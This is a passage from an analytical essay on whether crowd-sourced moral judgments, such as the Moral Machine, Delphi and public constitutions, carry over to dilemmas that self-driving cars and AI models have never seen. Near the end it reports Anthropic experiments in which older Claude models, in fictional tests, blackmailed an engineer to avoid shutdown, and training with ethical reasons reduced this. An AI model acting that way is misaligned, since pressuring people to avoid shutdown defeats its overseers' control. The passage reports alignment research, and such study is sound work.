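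Adding more respondents can't fix this. When A misreads a picture and C is distracted, their errors may cancel out. But the models of A, B and C all leave out the assurance, and so would the models of a million other people. The predictions would share this error even if every respondent had excellent and completely independent judgment.

Self-driving cars do meet cases their designers left out. In 2018 one killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a street. LaCroix (2022) writes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and that it made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The car failed to recognise what was in front of it, which is different from facing a moral dilemma. But a program that chooses between victims relies on the same kind of list of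 categories, and it keeps running even when a category is missing.

### Why most people may lean the wrong way

Even if the researchers notice the gap and ask the public about assurances, they still need a reason to trust the answers. In the jury theorem, errors cancel only if people are more likely to be right than wrong, and a crowd may meet this condition on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones.

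People often judge a new case by its resemblance to an old one. If the pedestrian signal was red when the car told the adults to cross, respondents may think of them as jaywalkers, whom the Moral Machine's visitors were fairly willing to sacrifice. Someone who thought longer might decide that the adults did nothing wrong, since they did what the car told them. If the resemblance misleads most respondents, they will err in the same direction.

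In an earlier illustration, a shared prejudice lowered each person's competence from 60% to 40% on 20% of questions, which left one person right 56% of the time and a huge crowd 80%. Suppose that in new dilemmas a shared mistake affects 60% of cases instead of 20%. One person is then right 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. A huge crowd is nearly always wrong on the affected cases and nearly always right on the rest, so it is right about 40% of the time. The individual's accuracy has fallen by eight percentage points and the crowd's by 40. Someone who had checked only familiar cases would think the crowd much more reliable than its members, but on new cases it is less reliable.

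These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that people share attitudes about unfamiliar agents. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. This kind of bias could affect judgments about the assurance, since respondents would have to decide how much the car is at fault.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* notes that large numbers of Americans once accepted slavery and the persecution of gay people, and argues that societies improved their views through dissent and debate. A survey about a new technology collects opinions before much of that debate has taken place, which is another reason for caution.

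People may also judge some new questions better than old ones, because they have had centuries to develop prejudices about age and sex but hardly any time to develop them about cars that talk to pedestrians. The argument therefore shows that crowds' success in known dilemmas is weak evidence of success in new ones, not that crowds fail in new ones.

### How far Delphi's judgments carried over

Delphi was the most ambitious early attempt to extend a crowd's judgments to situations the crowd had never seen. The Allen Institute for AI released it on 14 October 2021, and users began posting its answers on social media almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Its public website has received more than four million queries. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi showed "strong generalization capabilities in the face of novel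 ethical situations".

Most of the evidence comes from testing new examples of familiar kinds of case. Delphi scored 92.8% on examples it had not seen, but they came from the same collection of 1.7 million judgments as its training data. This test seems to have been undemanding. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that Delphi scored 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,700 judgments. Either the collection repeats the same patterns many times, or the language model underneath Delphi had already learned most of them from other text. In both cases, a high score is weak evidence that Delphi can judge unfamiliar kinds of situation.

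A harder test added context to ordinary actions. The researchers wrote 259 situations, such as ignoring a phone call, ignoring a friend's phone call, and ignoring a phone call during working hours. When an added detail made people judge an action more or less harshly, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the right amount. A linear rule with a fixed list of features couldn't have processed these details. But the actions and details were all everyday ones, so the test covered new combinations of familiar elements.

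One experiment came closer to withholding a kind of case. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of Delphi only on simple descriptions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included longer ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The first version scored 87.1% and the second 89.7%, although the mixture was only a seventh as large. Delphi therefore learned to handle complicated situations partly by seeing complicated examples. The researchers tested both versions on the full range of descriptions, so the 2.6-point gap may hide a larger one on the complicated descriptions.

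Delphi's failures are more informative about new cases. The researchers tested it on about 8,000 statements that a given group has a given human right, such as the right to own property. It disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, but with 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so most of the failures depended on a single word. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Its crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans, who may never have had a reason to think about it.

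The program also made mistakes that people rarely make. The researchers give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries that caused trouble. A survey designer wouldn't normally include this question, because everyone knows the answer. Collections of moral judgments tend to leave out questions with obvious answers, so a program that learns only from such a collection can get those questions wrong.

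*A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that the whole project is mistaken, and that a model like Delphi at best estimates what the population that supplied its data would say. Averaging a crowd's guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has one weight and a scale can confirm it. The paper denies that moral questions are like this.

The critics also ask how anyone could tell whether a collection of situations is representative. Researchers can compare a sample of people with a census, but nobody has a census of situations that call for moral judgment. Delphi's measured accuracy therefore depends on which situations its makers happened to collect, and it can't be used to estimate Delphi's accuracy on situations in general.

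### Newer tests of context

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) studied how context changes people's verdicts. They wrote 50 scenarios for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 people whether they blamed the person who did it, supported the person or felt neutral. For each action, their system groups scenarios that people judged similarly. It then uses a language model to find what the scenarios in a group have in common, such as the patient's explicit consent, and learns weights for these features.

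The system's predictions matched the most common human answer about 60% of the time. When the researchers asked the same language models directly for a verdict, the match rate was about 30%, which is no better than guessing among three answers. This suggests that human data can add a good deal to what a small language model learns from text. However, each scenario had only about 17 judges, so a few people could change which answer was most common. The test also covered only new contexts for six known actions. A seventh action would have no groups to join, and Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot abstain when it is unsure.

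*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows that the outcome also depends on which human judgment a program extends. The study gave six language models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, and the criminals from strangers to members of the witness's family. The models were asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people would report it, and whether the models themselves would. They nearly always rated reporting as right, but predicted that people would report family members much less often than strangers. Their own decisions were closer to what they rated as right than to what they expected people to do.

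A program that learned from what people do would therefore treat a new case involving a brother quite differently from a program that learned from what people call right. The study doesn't show which program would match a real crowd, since its check against human answers used four annotators and 80 scenarios. It varied only severity and closeness, so it too tested combinations of familiar features.

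The best evidence about features that nobody points out comes from Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*. They argue that most tests spare the machine the hardest part, picking out what is morally relevant, because whoever writes the scenario has already removed everything else. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios by listing the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining them, reaching a verdict and saying what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without being told who had written them. On every task, the models did at least as well as the ordinary people.

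The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered. The lowest-rated, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a score that corresponds to winning about 41% of comparisons with ordinary people's answers, down from about 53% in the first experiment. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as ordinary people.

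This is evidence that a machine can reason well about a feature once someone names it and still fail to notice it unaided, which is the problem with the car's assurance. But unlike the first set of scenarios, the second was both unpublished and full of distractions, so it isn't clear which difference caused the drop. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, which made the human standard higher than average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Although the buried features were new to the test, people had encountered them before, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a feature is new to everyone.

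### Language models on Moral Machine dilemmas

Several researchers have given the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models that had not been fitted to its visitors' answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares 75 versions of such models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Larger models came closer to the human results. The distance shrank by about 21% on average with each tenfold increase in parameters, so halving it would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones.

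All of the scenarios were only new combinations of the site's original nine factors. The study argues that the models couldn't have memorised the answers, because the factors combine in so many ways that the exact scenarios are unlikely to appear in any training text. But the human results amount to nine published numbers, and a model that had read about them could apply them to any combination without having seen the scenarios. Newspapers have reported for years that the site's visitors prefer to spare the young, but no published result shows how they feel about assurances.

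LaCroix objects to using the crowd's answers as a benchmark at all. A benchmark combines a set of data with a measure of success, which here is agreement with a survey. The benchmark uses the survey as a proxy for moral facts, which the survey didn't measure. LaCroix adds that philosophers invent dilemmas to compare cases, rather than to find the right answer. For example, they try to discover why people judge diverting a trolley towards one person differently from pushing one person in front of it. Grading a machine on a dilemma is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design.

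Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with the public is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that the survey would then be the right tool for measuring what people find acceptable, but complains that researchers often present it as a measure of ethics. This complaint is convincing, and researchers would answer it by describing the survey accurately. The claim that dilemmas have no right answer is more doubtful, and Kant and Mill would have rejected it.

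New dilemmas require an extra inference. A high score on the benchmark shows that a machine agrees with the crowd about old dilemmas. From this we have to infer what the crowd would say about a new one, and from that what is right. The same problem arises with language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that these evaluations concentrate on whether the models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios.

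### What defenders can say

Human drivers extrapolate too, so if we compare the car with a panicking driver, it is hardly an objection that the car's rule was made for other cases. No driver has practised choosing between three people who trusted a signal and two children, and a driver whose brakes have just failed won't reflect on the difference. The car compares less well with people who think about a case in advance, as designers have years to do. They can notice that a promise is involved even if nobody has listed promises as a feature, and can say that they are unsure. Unlike a single driver, a fleet also repeats a bad guess in every crash of that kind.

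A second reply is that linear rules are out of date. A capable language model is trained on a great deal of text about promises, trust and blame, so it could take the assurance into account if someone described it. Delphi could already adjust its verdicts to details that no fixed list contained, and current models are far more capable. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd decisions, but it changes where the decisions come from. If a model learned how much age matters from the crowd and how much promises matter from the rest of its training, the part of its verdict about the promise has no special connection to the respondents. That verdict may be wise, but its authority can't come from the respondents, because they weren't asked about promises.

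Defenders may also propose asking the crowd again. Jiang and colleagues did this with Delphi. They collected new judgments on selected queries that Delphi had got wrong on its public website, and trained an improved version, Delphi+. The failure rate on the human rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This helps, but it relies on someone noticing the failure. Visitors to a website can find thousands of failures without hurting anybody, but people might not discover that a car's rule left out assurances until someone died.

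### Tests before the car meets a new dilemma

Researchers usually test a fitted rule on a random selection of answers they kept back, which measures its performance on new instances. If they keep back a tenth of the Moral Machine's answers at random, both parts of the data will contain children, jaywalkers and dogs, so the test will include nothing unfamiliar.

A better test is to withhold a whole family of features. Researchers could imitate a crash with an unrecorded feature by fitting the weights only to dilemmas without children, then testing them on dilemmas with children. For A, B and C, the average weight per person would still be 0.7, but a child would get no extra weight. Three adults would score 2.1 and two children 1.4, so the rule would predict a 24% chance of sparing the children. The three respondents actually spare them 56% of the time on average, so the rule can be wrong by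 32 percentage points when it leaves out something that matters to people.

Researchers can repeat this for every family and adapt it to other kinds of novelty. They could fit the weights to groups of one to three people and test them on groups of four and five, or fit them without any animals and test the rule on a dog. A missing weight for fitness would probably do little harm, but a missing weight for age would probably do a lot. The range of results would roughly indicate how much harm an unknown feature might do. This estimate could be too pessimistic, since researchers chose the nine factors partly because they thought they mattered, or too optimistic, since an overlooked feature might matter more than any of them.

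Language models are harder to test this way because nobody can remove every mention of children from their training text. The closest substitute is to use unpublished scenarios, like those of Kilov and colleagues, but these are useful only until someone publishes them.

Another test measures how far a dilemma lies from the questions people answered. The simplest version checks whether each feature falls within the range those questions covered. It easily flags the two buses, because 40 is far outside a range of one to five. This check is cruder than the usual margin of error but more useful, because the margin of error is calculated on the assumption that the linear rule is correct. When every number in a dilemma is eight times larger, the children's lead and the margin of error both grow eightfold, so the program's confidence about which option should win does not change.

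No check on recorded features can detect the assurance, however, because crashes with and without it have identical descriptions, so the distance between them is zero. Researchers have to compare people's answers instead. The system built by Morlat and colleagues does something similar when people judge a new scenario about a known action. It compares the proportions who blame, support and feel neutral with those for each existing group of scenarios, and starts a new group if the difference from all of them exceeds a fixed threshold. It can therefore detect that people see a scenario differently even when its description looks ordinary.

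For a car, researchers could show the same dilemma to two random groups and mention the assurance to only one of them. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about seven percentage points in fewer than one survey in 20. If the groups differ by more than that, but the car's score is the same in both versions, the list of features is probably missing something.

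This still requires somebody to think of the assurance. Kilov and colleagues asked participants what else they would want to know before judging, and designers could ask respondents, accident investigators and pedestrians the same question. Some of them might ask what the car had told the people in the road.

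## Deciding what the machine does when a dilemma is new

Designers who discover that their survey left something out still have to decide how the car should handle it. They can give the car a cautious default or have it hand the case to a person. They can also ask the public again after people have learned about the case and debated it, correct the existing answers for ignorance and bias, or ask people for principles and reasons instead of choices.

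| Course | What it needs | How fast it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A simple rule, and a way to detect that the dilemma is new | At once | Ignores whatever makes the case unusual |
| Referral to a person | Someone informed and available | Minutes to days | The answer comes too late |
| Asking again after discussion | Participants, information and time | Weeks or months | People may follow the group instead of the better argument |
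| Correcting the judgments | Data on what distorts people's answers, and a standard of correctness | Months to prepare, then at once | Treats a sincere view as a mistake |
| Asking for principles and reasons | Statements people agree on, and a machine that can apply them | Months to prepare, then seconds or less | The principles conflict |

If a new dilemma arises seconds before a crash, only a default can help the car, because new surveys, corrections and principles all have to come beforehand. A designer who relies on them still needs a default for the cases nobody foresaw.

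### Defaults and referral

A designer who wants the machine to refer doubtful cases to a person has to decide how doubtful a case must be. Let p be the chance that the crowd's rule picks the wrong option, q the chance that the person does, L the harm of a wrong choice and D the harm of the delay. Referring the case is better when qL + D is less than pL, that is, when p > q + D/L.

Suppose that giving a kidney to the wrong patient counts as a harm of 10, waiting for a hospital ethics committee counts as 1, and the committee gets such cases wrong 10% of the time. Referring a case then has an expected harm of 1 + (0.1 × 10), or 2, so the hospital should refer it if the rule's chance of error is above 20%. Choosing the values 10 and 1 is also a moral judgment. The rule's chance of error is hard to estimate, and the best available figure comes from tests that withhold a family of features.

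The calculation is no use to a car without brakes. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers nearly 14 metres a second, so if the pedestrians are 30 metres ahead, it has about two seconds. It stays on course while it waits for an answer, so referring the decision would have the same effect as a default of staying on course.

Some medical decisions must be made too quickly for a committee to meet, but a program could still help. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. because a car crash had killed a donor. He had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney and no time to look at their charts.

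A default causes no delay, so if all mistakes are equally bad, it beats the crowd's rule whenever it is wrong less often. In an earlier illustration, a shared mistake left a huge crowd right in only 40% of new dilemmas. A car that tossed a coin between two options would be right more often, but designers will rarely know that they are in this situation.

The best-known default is to stay on course. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) read the German ethics commission's report as forbidding a car to change course and sacrifice people who were not involved. This rule is predictable and protects a bystander on the pavement, but it also makes the car hit five people to avoid hitting one. The Moral Machine's visitors slightly preferred staying on course, but Savulescu and colleagues suspect this preference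 may only be a bias towards leaving things as they are.

Time pressure and novelty call for different defaults. Szabo and Modgil argue that a machine short of time should rely on simple rules, because predicting consequences takes a lot of computation, especially when there are many possible actions and other people may react to them. But simple rules do badly in situations nobody foresaw when writing them. A rule against vehicles in a park protects pedestrians, but it would also keep out an ambulance that someone there needs. A car in an unfamiliar emergency has little time to predict consequences, and its simple rules may not suit the situation.

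The most useful default is therefore for the car to slow down whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar, before an emergency arises. It will then more often have time to stop, and a remote operator may even have time to help. However, journeys will be slower, and there may be some collisions from behind.

### Asking again after people have talked

Asking respondents again is sometimes necessary even when they have already judged some of the options. In an example from Szabo and Modgil, people say that a car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. On the road, the car can also scrape along the wall, which may injure the passenger and seriously injure one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil argue that the passenger's death, which seemed required when there were two options, now looks like a sacrifice beyond the call of duty. The voting-based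 car can't take this into account, because it scores each option independently of the others.

A natural response to a new dilemma is to give people more time and let them discuss it. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) tested the effects of both in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*. They asked 119 Japanese students whether to pull a lever that would kill one person and save five from a runaway trolley. The students answered within five seconds, then again with no time limit, and a third time after talking in groups of three or four for about five minutes. Support for pulling the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7%, and then to 37.0%.

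An influential theory in psychology predicts the opposite, because it associates counting lives with slow, careful thought. Hashimoto and colleagues think the students increasingly wanted to avoid responsibility. Agreement with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" rose after the discussion, and students who agreed more strongly were less willing to pull the lever. Agreement with statements about rights and dignity also rose, but it did not consistently predict their choices.

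However, every student answered in the same order and there was no comparison group, so some of the final drop may come from answering a third time. All the students were women attending the same lecture. They also imagined standing at the lever themselves, and people choosing a rule for cars may feel less personally responsible.

*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* reports a similar change among adults, who were less likely in a group than alone to choose the option that saved more people. Adolescents chose that option about as often in both settings, but only because changes in each direction cancelled out. A designer who compares only the totals before and after a discussion could therefore miss many changed minds.

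People can also change their answers without hearing arguments. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 10.6% of judgments weakened after participants learned only how certain other people were, twice the rate in the control group. Some of the effect of a discussion may likewise come from learning what others think. This weakens the case for treating the new verdict as evidence, because people who copy one another no longer make independent errors.

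Verdicts changed in these experiments, but researchers can't tell whether they improved, because there are no agreed correct answers to compare them with. Researchers can check for signs of improvement, such as whether participants understand the facts better and can explain the other side's argument. They could also collect private answers after the discussion and again a month later. If people go back to their original views, the group probably influenced them more than the arguments did.

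### Correcting what people said

US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and would reject it if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg build on this idea. They want to predict who people would say should get a kidney if they were informed, unconfused and unbiased.

Their method begins with features instead of cases. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators what should and should not affect who gets a kidney. They then remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. New respondents check the edited list, which leaves some features that people consider relevant, some they consider irrelevant and some they disagree about. In preliminary surveys, almost everybody wanted urgency, waiting time and the chance of success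 to count. The vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about criminal records and about how many children or elderly relatives depended on the patient.

Next, researchers present pairs of patients in which the features favor different patients. One might have waited longer, for example, while the other would live longer after the transplant. Respondents choose a patient or flip a coin, and a program fits a model to each person's choices. So far this resembles the voting-based car, except that people helped write the list of features, so the designers are less likely to overlook something important.

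The last step is to reduce bias. Researchers hide the features that respondents said should not count. A postcode can still reveal a patient's race or wealth, so researchers also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and adjust the model if those chances differ. They need a record of each patient's race to make this comparison.

To correct for ignorance, researchers vary how much they tell people. Suppose 70% of respondents prefer a patient who never drank to a heavy drinker, but only 55% of a similar group do so after learning that drinking did not cause the disease. The difference of 15 percentage points measures the effect of not knowing this, and a corrected model would predict 55% for both groups. To detect confusion, researchers vary how many features people have to consider at once. If a respondent gives great weight to age when each patient has nine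 features but not when each has three, confusion may be the reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell confusion apart from a reasonable response to context. They also had not tested all of these techniques.

The program is meant to check the surgeon's judgment, not replace it. Trained on his own judgments in hundreds of cases, it would predict what he would say when rested and informed. If the prediction matched his choice at 3 a.m., he could be more confident. If it differed, he would have a reason to think again, and to consult the ethics committee if there was time.

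Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they are only applying people's own standards, since hardly anyone defends judging from ignorance or prejudice. This argument is persuasive when a respondent says that wealth should not matter and then favours the rich, but less so when the respondent is among the minority who think wealth should matter, because the correction then overrules a sincere view.

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt that there is an unbiased view to recover. They criticise a related proposal, a program that advises users according to the values they have entered. They argue that people form their values afresh in each situation, so no one can ever state their "true" values free of bias. They also think that fixed constraints favour some moral principles over others. For instance, a ban on racial discrimination could stop a program from helping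 a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

If Liu and colleagues are right, a corrected model describes an imaginary person whom the respondent may not recognise. Researchers can partly test this by showing respondents the corrected verdict and the reason for the correction, then asking whether they accept it. Researchers should not assume that a respondent who says no is being stubborn.

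### Testing preferences against moral theories

Savulescu and colleagues would use ethical theories to challenge the public's answers directly. Their procedure, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, adapts Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together. Its purpose is to produce a policy rather than to settle which theory is true.

Policymakers first screen the survey data by excluding answers that depend on wording or passing moods, checking that the sample represents the population, and comparing what people say with what they do. This last comparison can be difficult. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Savulescu and colleagues take this as a reason to be wary of the surveys. But women who would never end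 a pregnancy may be less likely to take the test, so the two figures may describe different groups.

Citizens' juries can then discuss the issue, and their conclusions go to a smaller group that includes policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public. This group compares each preference with several moral theories. Savulescu and colleagues use utilitarianism, a Kantian view and contractualism as examples. On the Kantian view, everyone has an equal dignity that others may not trade away. On the contractualist view, the right choice is the one people would agree to if they did not know who they would be in the crash.

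| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Supports it | Supports it | Rejects it on a strict reading |
| Spare the young | Supports it | Probably supports it if the age gap is large | Rejects it |
| Spare women | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Spare people without disabilities | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Rejects it |

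All three theories reject the preference for women, so the group would dismiss it however popular it was. Saving more people has strong public support and the backing of two theories, so it has a good claim to shape policy. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 participants would save five people over one, and the other two would toss a coin. A preference based on age is harder to judge, and German law would forbid the car to act on it anyway. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. They suggest giving more weight to theories that match the public's views, but this restores some of the majority power that the theories were meant to check.

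The result also depends on which theories are used. If the group counted two versions of the Kantian view separately, the theories would split two against two on saving more people. Savulescu and colleagues mainly want to use theories that moral philosophers take seriously after decades of criticism, which gives philosophers considerable influence over what counts as a mistake. The alternative is to use principles that the public already accepts, but then a popular prejudice could pass the test because an equally popular principle supports it.

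Screening can also let through a preference that depends on how researchers asked the question. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat young and old equally when given that option, although Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's results robust. Any screening should include a test that offers equal treatment as an option.

Moral theories may be most useful for new dilemmas before the survey is run. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine study did not report how people thought responsibility for the risk should count, although contractualists can appeal to what each person deserves. A philosopher who read the survey's list of features beforehand might have noticed that promises were missing.

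### Asking for principles and reasons

A choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give an example from the ratings that developers use to train language models. A user wrote a sentence with two nonsense words, and a rater preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A program might infer that people like detail, but the rater had explained that the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Someone who knows that reason can apply it to a reply of any length.

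Developers of language models have made the most use of this approach. In constitutional AI, they write a list of principles in ordinary language, called a constitution, and train the model to prefer replies that follow it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up such a list with the public in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

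A program divided the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did, and included statements that scored above a threshold of about 0.72. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and the statement was included. If 99% and 60% agreed, the score was 0.594 and the statement was left out, however small the second group was. This protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but tends to exclude whatever people disagree about.

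About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic had written. The public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

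They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict, as they do in a moral dilemma. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process gives no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results on voting. It recommends methods for electing several winners at once, which could help the chosen principles represent different groups fairly. Those methods would improve the list, but its principles could still conflict.

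In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

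Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences. But it declined to allow political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants supported both. OpenAI had reasons, such as the risk of mass manipulation, that participants looking at single replies might not have considered. It did not show them its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted those reasons. OpenAI has since written in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

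Bell and colleagues built a constitution from reasons that raters had given for particular choices and from general statements about how AI should behave. The general statements matter because raters rarely get a chance to object to kinds of harm that the model already avoids. Participants preferred this constitution to one that a program had inferred from choices alone, and considered it more coherent and better grounded morally. But they were judging the documents, and the two constitutions made little difference to the trained models' benchmark scores.

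*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens keep testing and revising a constitution, which would allow new dilemmas to change the rules. In a simulation, the process still worked when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the smaller body that deliberated on the rules had good intentions. Real citizens acting in bad faith may be harder to resist than simulated ones, and the result makes it crucial how the members of that body are chosen.

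Some newer exercises are larger or more detailed but don't ask the public for principles. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The company also published an 84-page constitution in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document explains to the model the reasons behind its values.

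### Whether reasons carry over to new cases

The best evidence that explanations help in unfamiliar situations comes from training experiments at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting.

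However, training on cases that closely resembled the test did not improve results on separate audits for other kinds of misbehaviour. Examples in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. On the original test, they matched the results of training on 28 times as much material resembling it, and they gave the best overall result on a separate audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

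In these experiments, language models wrote the training examples, and the reasons reflected Anthropic's constitution and instructions rather than a crowd's views. The results make it more plausible that a machine could generalize further from people's reasons than from their verdicts, but they don't show that it would generalize as those people would. A direct test would collect only choices from half of a crowd, and both choices and reasons from the other half. Researchers could then compare how well models trained on each set predicted people's judgments about dilemmas with a feature missing from both sets.

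### When the car has told people to cross

In the earlier example, the car's display indicated to three adults that it was safe to cross. The car's brakes have failed, and it can avoid the adults straight ahead only by hitting two children. The crowd's old weights favour the children, so the car stays on course and hits the adults. A default of staying on course has the same result, and two seconds is too little time to consult anyone.

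If the designers foresee this case, they can describe it to the public, let people discuss it and ask again. If the new answers give even modest weight to having relied on the display, the car will swerve. But if discussion makes people reluctant to take responsibility, as it may have done with the students in Hashimoto and colleagues' study, many will choose to stay on course whoever is in the way. The designers should therefore put the adults straight ahead in half the questions and the children in the other half. Otherwise the program could treat a reluctance to swerve as a lack of concern about the display.

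To correct for respondents' ignorance of the display, researchers could mention it to only half of them. If that half is much more willing to save the adults, and agrees that the display is relevant, its answers are the better guide. The moral theories also give reasons to count the car's assurance. A Kantian can object to sacrificing people who trusted the car, and a contractualist, not knowing who would need the signals, would want them to be reliable. A utilitarian can add that more people will die if pedestrians stop believing the displays, but would also count the years of life the children would lose. Even together, the theories don't provide a numerical weight for the assurance that could be programmed into the car.

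If asked for principles, the public might agree that a car must not sacrifice people who relied on its signals, and also that it should protect children first. If 95% of one group and 90% of the other supported each principle, both would score 0.855 and enter the constitution, although they conflict in this crash. People's reasons might help rank the principles. Some may support the first because the adults gave up the chance to protect themselves when they trusted the car, but young children never had much chance to protect themselves either. Others may think the car's makers owe more to people the car has misled. Until the designers find out which reason matters more and rank the principles, the car will fall back on its default and hit the three adults it told to cross.
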